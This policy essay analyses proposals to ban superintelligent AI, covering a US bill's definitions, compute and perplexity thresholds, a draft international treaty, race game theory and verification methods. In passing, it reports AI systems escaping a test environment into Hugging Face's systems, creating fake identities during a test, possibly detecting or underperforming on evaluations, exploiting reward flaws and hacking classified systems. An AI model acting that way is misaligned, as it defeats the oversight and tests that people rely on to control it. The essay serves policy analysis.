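Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called a ban on advances in AI a profound mistake. In a statement published by ITIF (2026), he said that more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. In response to such concerns, Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too was excited about medical breakthroughs. Whether they really disagree depends largely on how the bill defines the systems it bans. A ban that covered only systems able to overthrow governments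 would do patients little harm, but one that covered every model able to speed up AI research might harm them a great deal. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, gave the sponsors credit for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. That Congress ends in early January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

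### Defining superintelligence by outcome

American bills use different names for AI that matches human intelligence. S. 2604, a 2025 Senate bill on military planning, defines artificial general intelligence as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to BillTrack50. This is close to what Sanders and Casar's summary called superintelligence, a word that usually means AI well beyond human level. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the summary's definition might have covered a product that was already on sale.

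Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on the market, writes software, translates, answers questions about law and medicine, and does advanced mathematics, all better than most people could. These tasks probably count as a "broad range" under the definition, so a prosecutor would have had a good case under the summary.

The introduced bill sets a higher standard by requiring the system to beat people in "most" domains or tasks. When Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, none, including Fable 5.2, met the standard for an employee on any task. Most adults could not have met that standard either. Fable 5.2 might already be illegal if the law compares AI with an average adult, but it probably falls short of the bill's threshold if the comparison is with professionals.

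The result also depends on how a court counts tasks. Suppose it lists 20 tasks, of which 12 are short and easy to check and eight are long projects. A model that beats people at all the short tasks but none of the projects wins on 60 per cent of the list, so it counts as superintelligent. If the court instead splits each project into three tasks, the list grows to 36 and the same model wins on only a third of them. The phrase "domains or tasks" does not specify which list the court should use.

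Another Senate bill narrows the category by adding conditions. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes Senator Josh Hawley's proposal for a federal programme to assess advanced AI. The programme would have to examine systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. A model that only did well in exams would not fit that description. But the bill sets out what officials must study, so a mistaken definition matters less than it would in a law with prison penalties.

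Lawyers have a more basic objection to defining a ban by its outcome. A driver can obey a speed limit by watching the speedometer, but a developer that has to test a finished model to find out what it can do may not learn that it has broken the law until afterwards. The problem is worse for a system able to disempower humanity, because the only conclusive proof of that ability would be the catastrophe itself, and no court would be left to enforce the ban.

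Supporters of a ban reply that laws often punish dangerous conduct before it does any harm. For instance, European regulators can fine a company for failing to secure personal data even if nobody steals any. The bill similarly refers to what a system can do, so prosecutors would not have to wait for it to act. Supporters also argue that developers could test partly trained versions of a model and stop when the results approached the legal limit. This would work if abilities grow gradually, but not if an important one appears late in training or only after someone connects the model to new tools.

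Legislators could instead ban every system above a certain size unless its developer showed that it lacked the dangerous abilities. They could then narrow the ban as scientists learned more. This would avoid a long wait for a perfect definition, but it would forbid many harmless systems in the meantime. Proving that a model cannot do something is also much harder than showing that it can.

Another reply is that courts apply vague words such as "reasonable" all the time. British tax law lets the authorities cancel an abusive scheme that follows the letter of the rules. American judges are less tolerant of vagueness in criminal law, because people need fair notice of what could put them in prison. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down as too vague part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury". A defendant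 could similarly argue that a ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence is too vague, although a court might accept the phrase if the bill's list of six traits made it specific enough.

The recklessness standard makes the law fairer to a developer who is taken by surprise, because a prosecutor would normally have to show that the developer had consciously ignored a serious risk of building a banned system. But as long as experts disagree about whether superintelligence is possible, a developer could defend itself in court by quoting the sceptics and saying that the risk had not seemed serious.

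### Precursor traits

Nuclear inspectors measure material, so they do not have to judge whether a country could end the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, a figure based on physics. Lawmakers who list precursor traits for superintelligence are trying to do something similar, but they have no theory for determining how much of a trait is dangerous, and current models already show some of each of the five publicly reported traits.

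| Trait in the bill | What current models do | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Carry out part of the research at leading companies | How large a part, and how much faster than before |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | An OpenAI model left its test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems | Whether this counts when the developer had switched off the safeguards |
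| Helping to design weapons of mass destruction | Explain much of the underlying science | How much help goes beyond a textbook |
| Deceiving people | Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during a British test | Whether bluffing in a game counts |
| Modifying its own functions | Edit software, which can include the software that runs them | Whether a model has to change its own weights |

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. Schlangen bases this on a press release in which the sponsors said that today's models can "automate research to build smarter AI", which is very close to the first trait. A prosecutor or a rival company could quote the press release, although it does not settle what the statute means.

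The evidence on that trait is mixed. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that in August 2026, AI systems completed 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. But according to the *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If "automate" means doing the whole job, no current model qualifies. If it means doing any part of the job, the ban would also cover old programs that search automatically for good neural network settings, which nobody thinks are close to superintelligence.

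"Greatly accelerate" is easier to apply to current models. A court could reasonably count the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic as great acceleration, but it would have more trouble if the true figure were at the bottom of METR's plausible range. The same model would also speed up research much less at a laboratory with few chips for experiments, so it could be legal at one company and illegal at another.

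A ban on possession also gives companies a reason not to test their models for listed traits, because a company that found one would have produced evidence of its own crime. Regulators need companies to run those tests. The sponsors want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that they expect companies to come forward, but their summary mentions no protection for those that do. Lawmakers could fix this by exempting companies that promptly report a listed trait and stop using the model.

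Casar has since suggested a narrower law. Early in November 2026, the day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. In an interview released on 11 November, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on RSI would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. He wanted it to last until people had better control of the situation, so it would be a moratorium rather than a permanent ban.

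When the interviewer asked how this would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which does not help much because it uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. AISI uses the term for the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention. A skinny bill with that definition would not cover today's models, but a company could avoid it by keeping one employee to approve whatever the AI proposed. If the bill used "automate or greatly accelerate" instead, it would no longer be narrow, since it might cover every leading model.

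A measured rate of progress would be a middle course. Cotra explains that the doubling in Anthropic's own safety threshold is measured against the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to the research. Legislators could write a similar test into a conditional rule, but they would have to decide who measures the rate. A company measuring its own progress could choose a flattering baseline. Outside measurement can be hard for the public to check, as METR's team had to leave most of its best evidence out of its public report.

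### Computing power

Developers know roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts. For a typical language model, the number of operations is about six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of text fragments it trains on. Training takes about two operations per weight to process each fragment and four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion fragments therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the bill's threshold for the pause. Training one with 120 billion weights on the same text takes about 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

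This mostly solves the problem of learning about a breach too late, and inspectors could check the answer against a data centre's chips and electricity use. But computing power is only a rough guide to ability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The pause would therefore cover new models no more capable than one the public has used for years, as well as any scientific model that needed as much computation.

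The line would also miss more dangerous models as methods improved. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. At that rate, developers could match today's 10^25-operation model in two years with an eighth of the compute, well below the legal line. AI that speeds up research might shorten that time. A simple count of training operations would also miss much of the ability a model gains when a company trains it on a larger model's answers or lets it spend more time on each question after training.

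The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure with milder consequences. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, so its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can change the figure. If the threshold is too low, the developer of a harmless model has to meet these extra requirements, whereas under Sanders and Casar's pause it would have to stop work.

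### Measured performance

A law could avoid these guesses by relying on tests of what a model can do. One possible test is a 2025 framework from a large group that includes the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of inflated claims about AI. AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms* describes the framework, which aims to standardise the term "artificial general intelligence" and measure how far current models fall short of it. It scores ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, mathematics and memory, and weights them equally. GPT-5, the leading OpenAI model at the time, scored under 60 per cent overall and zero for storing long-term memories.

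A single total is easy to write into law, but it doesn't show where a model is weak. A model with perfect scores in everything except long-term memory would get 90 per cent, and so would a model that was slightly weak at everything. If the legal limit were 95 per cent, a company could sell a model with one ability unfinished and let customers add the missing part. Companies could also train a model to do badly on the official test, or the model might detect the test and behave differently during it.

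OpenAI's leaders have suggested a much simpler measure. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure. A legislature could use the same measure, although the proposal was for an agreement between companies.

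Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. As the model reads, it assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the fragments that actually came next. If a model gave the right fragment a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in the next, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

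Perplexity is attractive as a legal threshold because developers can forecast it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final prediction error from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. A company could therefore tell before a large training run whether the model would cross a legal limit on perplexity. Unlike a limit on compute, this limit would also account for better training methods, which lower perplexity for the same compute.

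However, perplexity has no natural threshold that corresponds to human ability. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. By that standard, AI passed human ability years ago, when it could barely write a working program. Companies would have to choose a perplexity score and then test which abilities models have at that score.

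Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 research showing that prediction error falls smoothly as developers add compute, replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity, which measures prediction error, misses much of what makes models capable. He also argued that companies could easily game it and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

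His first and last points are connected. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks, which can make it far better at programming without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep making its model more capable in this way. That could be worse for safety, since a model trained on rewards may learn to exploit flaws in the task. A company could game the measure even more simply by making its model's stated probabilities less confident, which would raise the perplexity without reducing the model's knowledge. Testers could catch this by adjusting the probabilities themselves, but they would need detailed access to the model. They would also need fresh text, because a model is unusually good at predicting text it was trained on.

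Jared Kaplan's objections are strong reasons not to make perplexity the only legal test. They matter less if regulators use perplexity as an early warning. Regulators could then respond to a large forecast improvement by requiring the company to run broader tests before releasing the model, or even before using it internally.

### Banning a use in a particular place

European lawmakers took a different approach to a technology they suspected did not work. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies sell software that they say can tell from a face or voice whether someone is bored, angry or stressed. The Act's preamble expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, because people show feelings differently across cultures and situations,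 and even the same person may not always show them the same way. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, where someone could lose a job or a place on a course because of a wrong reading.

The ban defines the software by its purpose and where people use it, so nobody has to measure how good it is. A company breaks the law by using a camera to monitor its employees' moods even if the results are worthless. Doubts about whether the software works strengthen the case for this ban, since software may harm people because it is unreliable. By contrast, the danger that Sanders and Casar describe from superintelligence would arise only if the technology worked.

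The emotion recognition ban still has gaps. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' emotions, but it may use it to detect an angry customer. The Commission also interprets the ban as covering only biometric data, so a manager who can't legally use software to infer workers' moods from their faces can use it to analyse the wording of their emails instead. These gaps leave some people unprotected, but they don't make the main rule hard to follow.

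A ban on particular uses would not work as well against superintelligence. ENMOD could restrict hostile use without restricting the techniques because a state has to decide to use a weapon. A superintelligent system might cause harm during testing, before anyone had sold it or chosen a purpose for it. Legislators could ban trying to build one, which would at least cover companies that announced the aim. Meta, for example, named a division Superintelligence Labs in 2025, though it could easily change the name.

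The European method fits Casar's narrower bill better, because recursive self-improvement is a company practice as well as a model capability. A law could forbid a company to let AI start a training run for its successor without a named person's approval. Inspectors could check the records for each run, and the company would know beforehand whether a run would break the rule. Inspectors would also have to check that the named person had time to understand what the AI was proposing, or the approval would soon become a formality.

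## Would an early ban on frontier AI hold?

Even a well-drafted ban on superintelligence could lapse if powerful governments stopped supporting it. The ban on dropping bombs from balloons lapsed once aircraft looked valuable and armies had no substitute for them. Frontier AI already looks valuable, but few companies can build it, and they need data centres that are hard to hide.

### The case for a ban

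The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which governments would lift only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed safely and keep control, and the public strongly supported going ahead. Its first signatories included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By mid-2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

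Nobody has the job of judging when scientists agree, so the ban could outlast the doubts behind it or end early under political pressure. Public support is easier to measure. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports a poll for the institute in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not show this, because someone can want more regulation without opposing superintelligence itself.

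The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, called it only a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". But in practice, developers would have to stop until both conditions held.

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that no country has an interest in anyone building a superintelligent system. Miotti reasons that such a system would pursue its own objectives and that nobody knows how to control one, so the country that built it would be in as much danger as its rivals. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, reaches the same conclusion in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*.

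This argument persuades only governments that expect to lose control of the system. A government that trusted its own companies to manage it would expect a huge advantage over its rivals, and so would have a reason to build it quickly. The argument also leaves out models just short of superintelligence, which people might still be able to control and which could be very useful in a war. Two governments could agree never to build superintelligence and still race to build the most capable model short of it, without knowing where one ends and the other begins.

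Miotti points out that people were also pessimistic about nuclear non-proliferation, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the nuclear powers kept their weapons, so their record is a precedent for not using a dangerous technology, which is easier than not building it.

### What an international ban would involve

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley published a draft treaty that shows what such a ban might require. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The draft has these limits:

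| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Over 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Under 10^22 operations | Allowed without oversight |
| Further training of an existing model | Over 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

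The last rule would affect few hobbyists, because 16 Nvidia H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. That many chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, the banned level. A data centre with 100,000 of them could reach that level in under three hours.

The ban on training starts at a tenth of the level at which Sanders and Casar's bill would pause development. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had already used about four times as much computing as the ban would allow to train its R1 model. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will make models of a given size more capable.

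Each member country would have 120 days to find and declare its larger clusters of chips. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell them to non-members.

The treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, spreads it across many small sites or improves AI chips. Scientists could still work on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis. Officials would check on research by interviewing people who had worked in the restricted fields, and member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

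If one member suspected another, it could ask for an inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the whole Executive Council must consent to each inspection, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own sites, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can block action under ENMOD. The other country could still use its intelligence agencies, and would probably take the refusal as a sign of guilt.

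Members could impose sanctions on a country that broke the ban or never joined it, then sabotage its facilities, seize its chips or, as a last resort, launch military strikes. A threat to bomb a data centre is much more believable against a small country than against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would have to give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

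Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Inspections might expose secrets, and governments might abuse their power to monitor computing and track researchers. They consider the plan worthwhile even if the chance of human extinction is only 10 per cent. Someone who agrees with Jerry Kaplan that computers have no goals of their own would put the chance far lower and think the plan sacrifices far too much.

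### Commercial and military value

Armies had little use for artificial hurricanes they couldn't aim, and few people seem to want a cloned child. Frontier AI is more like heritable gene editing, which companies hope to sell, but it involves far more money. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence that involves investing over $53 billion.

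Frontier AI also has obvious military value. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency, as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Jerry Kaplan suspects that many of the thousands of flaws Mythos reportedly found were the same few bugs in different forms. Even so, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models, which suggests it saw them as an advantage worth protecting.

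The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that an American ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China", citing Alibaba's plan. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to ask when a country would still choose to pause. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that hurts both.

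In a simplified version of the model, the states are equally matched, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so each can expect 0.5. A state that breaks the pause has an 85% chance of a safe win and a 15% chance of catastrophe, so it can expect 0.85 − 0.15C. Each state therefore does better by cheating unless C is more than about 2.3, which would make a catastrophe over twice as bad as a safe win is good.

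If the rival is already racing, the first state does worse by pausing. Assuming that a second racer adds no risk, the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent whether or not the first state races, and racing gives it an even chance of winning. When C is high, two states will both pause if they trust each other but may both race if they don't. In the full model, however, a high enough C makes pausing the better choice even against a racing rival.

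If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of 0, C would have to exceed only about 1.3 for the pause to hold. This suggests governments could make a ban more stable by promising to share the benefits of any superintelligence that somebody later builds safely.

Roussel and colleagues admit that the scope for a moratorium appears limited now, but they think it is growing as people worry more about losing control. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement. The paper's result also depends on what leaders believe about C, which no experiment can measure.

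Leaders must also see the terms as fair. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The draft AI treaty gives China the same veto as the United States, which partly addresses this concern. But American companies would keep the best existing models while Chinese companies lost the chance to overtake them, and smaller countries would have little say.

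### Substitutes

People who want a specific benefit from AI may not need superintelligence. The draft treaty would let them keep today's models and would exempt new ones for particular uses, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, from its training limits. Supporters of the statement similarly propose controllable tools for health, energy and education.

Jerry Kaplan replies that AI someone might use to design a deadly virus could also help design a universal vaccine, so a ban could deprive people of protection they need. The exemptions only partly address this objection, because much of the recent progress in science has come from general models, and nobody knows how well narrow models could do the same work.

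Heritable gene editing is the closest parallel to frontier AI. Embryo testing lets most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease have a child without it, but it cannot give a child traits that neither parent carries. Existing AI may similarly satisfy most users, but not a government that wants to outdo a rival.

### The number of capable actors

Only a few organisations can now develop frontier AI, just as only a few governments could have attempted weather warfare. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the processors' finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory the chips need. Neither cloning nor gene editing depends on such a concentrated supply of equipment.

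China is building its own supply chain, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to a million H100s into the country. They also put the American lead over the nearest Chinese company at only about six months in late 2025. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so the best models that anyone can download are probably not much further behind. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the draft treaty's training limit, and nobody can recall those whose weights have been released.

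Better algorithms are a more serious threat to a ban. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Sixteen H100s would need two years to train a model at today's banned level. After a year of algorithmic progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about eight months at the slower rate, or 12 days at the faster one.

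Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the level of computing at which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point". Satellites, for instance, become much less useful to inspectors when a dangerous model needs only a thousand chips, but sales records might still help them find the chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. A ban on large training runs would then be about as hard to enforce as a ban on gene editing, which many laboratories have the skills to do.

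Scher and colleagues would delay this by restricting the research. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and probably only hundreds are essential, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them in secret. Barnett, who helped draft the treaty, warns that the restrictions would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research. That is a serious weakness now that AI seems to account for much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

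A ban in one country could also send the work elsewhere or underground, as *From Slaves to Synths?* warns. American gene-editing companies have considered the United Arab Emirates and Honduras. Moving would be harder for an AI company, because it would need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and the countries that control the chip supply could refuse to sell. But the Emirates are already building a very large AI data centre.

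Scher and colleagues accept that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Writing for RUSI, Browne proposes that Britain ban superintelligence first and then build a coalition. A British ban would do little to slow the leading American companies, so its value would depend on whether other countries followed.

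### Visibility

Training a frontier model is easier to detect than weather warfare or heritable gene editing because it takes a data centre that may use as much power as a small city. Miotti notes that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to track the construction of one in the Emirates. The victims of weather warfare, by contrast, might have blamed nature, and the world learned of the first gene-edited babies because He Jiankui announced them.

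In Persuasion, Jerry Kaplan objects that a large data centre might be mining bitcoin, streaming films or processing Amazon orders. Satellite images can't rule this out, but an inspector inside the building usually could. AI chips have unusually large, fast memory and circuits specialised for the arithmetic that neural networks need. With current methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore install slow cables that let a company serve its customers but not train a large model. This restriction may become less reliable, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use.

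*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check what large numbers of chips are doing. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start these last three fairly quickly, though a loyal team might keep its work secret. Cheats could probably get round the technical checks until engineers improve them substantially.

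Proposals have since become more specific. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors record a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The owner would later have to show that its declared work accounted for all of it. Inspectors would still need to decide whether that work was allowed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the methods best suited to checking a treaty need more research or are speculative, and that the methods governments could use today are of limited help.

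Small clusters are harder to find than large ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100, yet the rule they propose starts at 16 H100s. Governments may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres.

The hardest violation to detect would be the use of a dangerous model that already existed. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. The largest open models are about a terabyte and fit on a cheap portable drive, so no government could prove that it had deleted every copy. The draft treaty focuses on training because its drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models could not obviously do much to advance AI research. That judgement looks out of date given Anthropic's recent progress. If today's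 models can help to build superintelligence, inspectors would have to monitor how people use them as well as how companies train new ones.

### Moral revulsion and a clear line

Many people immediately found the idea of cloning a child repugnant. Attitudes to AI are closer to attitudes to gene editing, where people may welcome a cure for disease but fear designer babies. Supporters of the statement similarly praise AI that could treat illness but condemn the attempt to build superintelligence. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. This fear of an outcome could fade if new models kept appearing without disaster.

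Concern about AI has led to few bans so far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that national bans on AI practices are rarest for the most severe risks. Countries tend to pass bans where legislators can extend an existing law, and none has a law about machines that escape human control.

A ban on frontier AI would be clearer if it limited training than if it prohibited "superintelligence". That term is at least as vague as the "severe" effects in ENMOD, and Jerry Kaplan argues that no test separates superintelligence from current AI. The draft treaty avoids this problem by presuming that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. That rule is nearly as clear as a ban on placing a cloned embryo in a womb.

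The line for cloning can stay where it is, but a limit on computing has to fall as algorithms improve. Each reduction would forbid work that was legal the year before and start a new argument with the people doing it. The treaty lets its director-general lower the limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it.

### What the earlier bans did not face

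Frontier AI has most in common with heritable gene editing, because companies want to sell both and many experts expect both to work. But when European governments banned heritable editing in 1997, nobody had the tools for it or had invested much in it. A ban on superintelligence would reduce the value of data centres that companies have already built to train better models. Investors would lose money immediately, but nobody would see the disaster that the ban prevented.

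People also use frontier AI every day, which was never true of artificial hurricanes or cloning for reproduction. Farmers paid for cloud seeding and couples paid for IVF, but the bans covered neither. The draft treaty would likewise let people keep the models they have. Barnett nevertheless lists society's growing dependence on AI among the changes that could make restraint impossible, and thinks this dependence would be difficult to reverse. A government would need strong evidence of danger to justify telling hospitals and businesses that their software would stop improving for decades.

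AI also advances toward the banned capability gradually. A doctor either places a cloned embryo in a womb or does not, but a company training its next model does much the same as it did last year, with more chips or better methods. A company could therefore reach the banned capability without any single step looking like the start of a violation, and each company can argue that its next model is safe.

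The same continuity gives governments some warning. The negotiators of ENMOD had little more than MacDonald's speculation to guide them, whereas officials can test each new AI model for its ability to hack into computers or its tendency to get around restrictions. If successive models looked more dangerous in these tests, leaders might accept Miotti's argument before anyone built a superintelligence.

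## When is it worth restricting something that may prove impossible?

When qualified people disagree about whether anyone can build a dangerous capability, a government can ban it now, wait for proof, or adopt a conditional rule that restricts nobody until a stated sign of the capability appears. How likely the capability is to be feasible is only one factor in whether an early ban is worthwhile, and often not the most important. Yet debates about these policies tend to turn into debates about feasibility, as they did when Gordon MacDonald and Pierre St. Amand gave the Senate different views of artificial earthquakes.

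### A test for banning early

If the capability turns out to be impossible, a government that waited will have lost nothing, while one that banned it will have paid for enforcement and stopped any related research the ban also covered. A ban causes this loss, C, whether or not the capability is feasible.

If the capability is feasible, an early ban also deprives people of the good it would have done them in the meantime. Call this loss B. Banning early averts extra harm only if proof of feasibility would have come too late, because a government that waits for proof and still acts in time ends up with the same ban a few years later. Proof could come too late because the harm had already occurred or because nobody could enforce a ban any more. Let q be the chance that proof comes too late, H the harm, and r the share of it that an early ban would avert. The expected gain from banning early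 is then q × r × H.

With p as the chance that the capability is feasible, banning now beats waiting when

p(qrH − B) > C

H is the expected harm if somebody builds the capability. A capability can be feasible and harmless, so someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of disaster if it is built should set H to a tenth of the disaster's size.

Suppose H is 1,000, r is 0.5 and B is 50. The units are arbitrary and the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for AI.

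| Ban | Chance that proof comes too late (q) | Cost paid either way (C) | Banning now beats waiting if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, with little warning | 0.3 | 5 | p exceeds 5% |
| Broad, with little warning | 0.3 | 40 | p exceeds 40% |
| Narrow, with ample warning | 0.1 | 5 | Never |

In the top row, qrH is 150, and subtracting B leaves 100, so the ban is worthwhile once p exceeds 5 per cent. Someone who thinks the capability is 20 per cent likely to be feasible and someone who thinks it is 90 per cent likely should both support it. If the ban covers so much neighbouring research that C rises to 40, only the second person should support it. In the bottom row, qrH is only 50, the same as B, so the ban is not worthwhile even if everyone is certain the capability is feasible.

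In this example, warning time and breadth matter more than the odds of feasibility. With C at 5, banning a capability that has a 5 per cent chance of being feasible is worthwhile if q exceeds 30 per cent. If the capability is certain to be feasible, which is twenty times as likely, q must still exceed 11 per cent, more than a third of the first threshold.

A narrow ban restricts less useful work, but people may get round it, which makes drafting harder. If they do so often enough to reduce r from 0.5 to 0.2, the narrow ban in the top row is worthwhile only when p exceeds 50 per cent. Legislators faced the same choice between narrow and broad bans over cloning, where a ban that also covered research cloning probably held back science much more.

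For cloning, q was probably small. A first cloned child might have suffered, but the birth would not have stopped governments from banning a second. In 2001 the British Parliament passed its ban less than three weeks after a court found a gap in the existing law. With superintelligence, the proof that it is feasible might be a system that people could no longer control. It is therefore more useful to ask how much warning people would get before then than whether superintelligence is possible.

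A conditional rule lowers q, the chance of acting too late. Suppose that reporting and testing cost 2 and reduce q from 30 to 10 per cent. If we ignore false alarms and whatever people lose between the sign and the proof, this rule beats waiting once p exceeds 2 per cent. It also beats the narrow ban at every value of p, because it costs less and averts enough harm that the ban's extra cost is never justified. But if the sign is unreliable and the rule cuts q only to 20 per cent, the ban is better whenever p exceeds 6 per cent. The case for a conditional rule therefore depends on how reliable the sign is.

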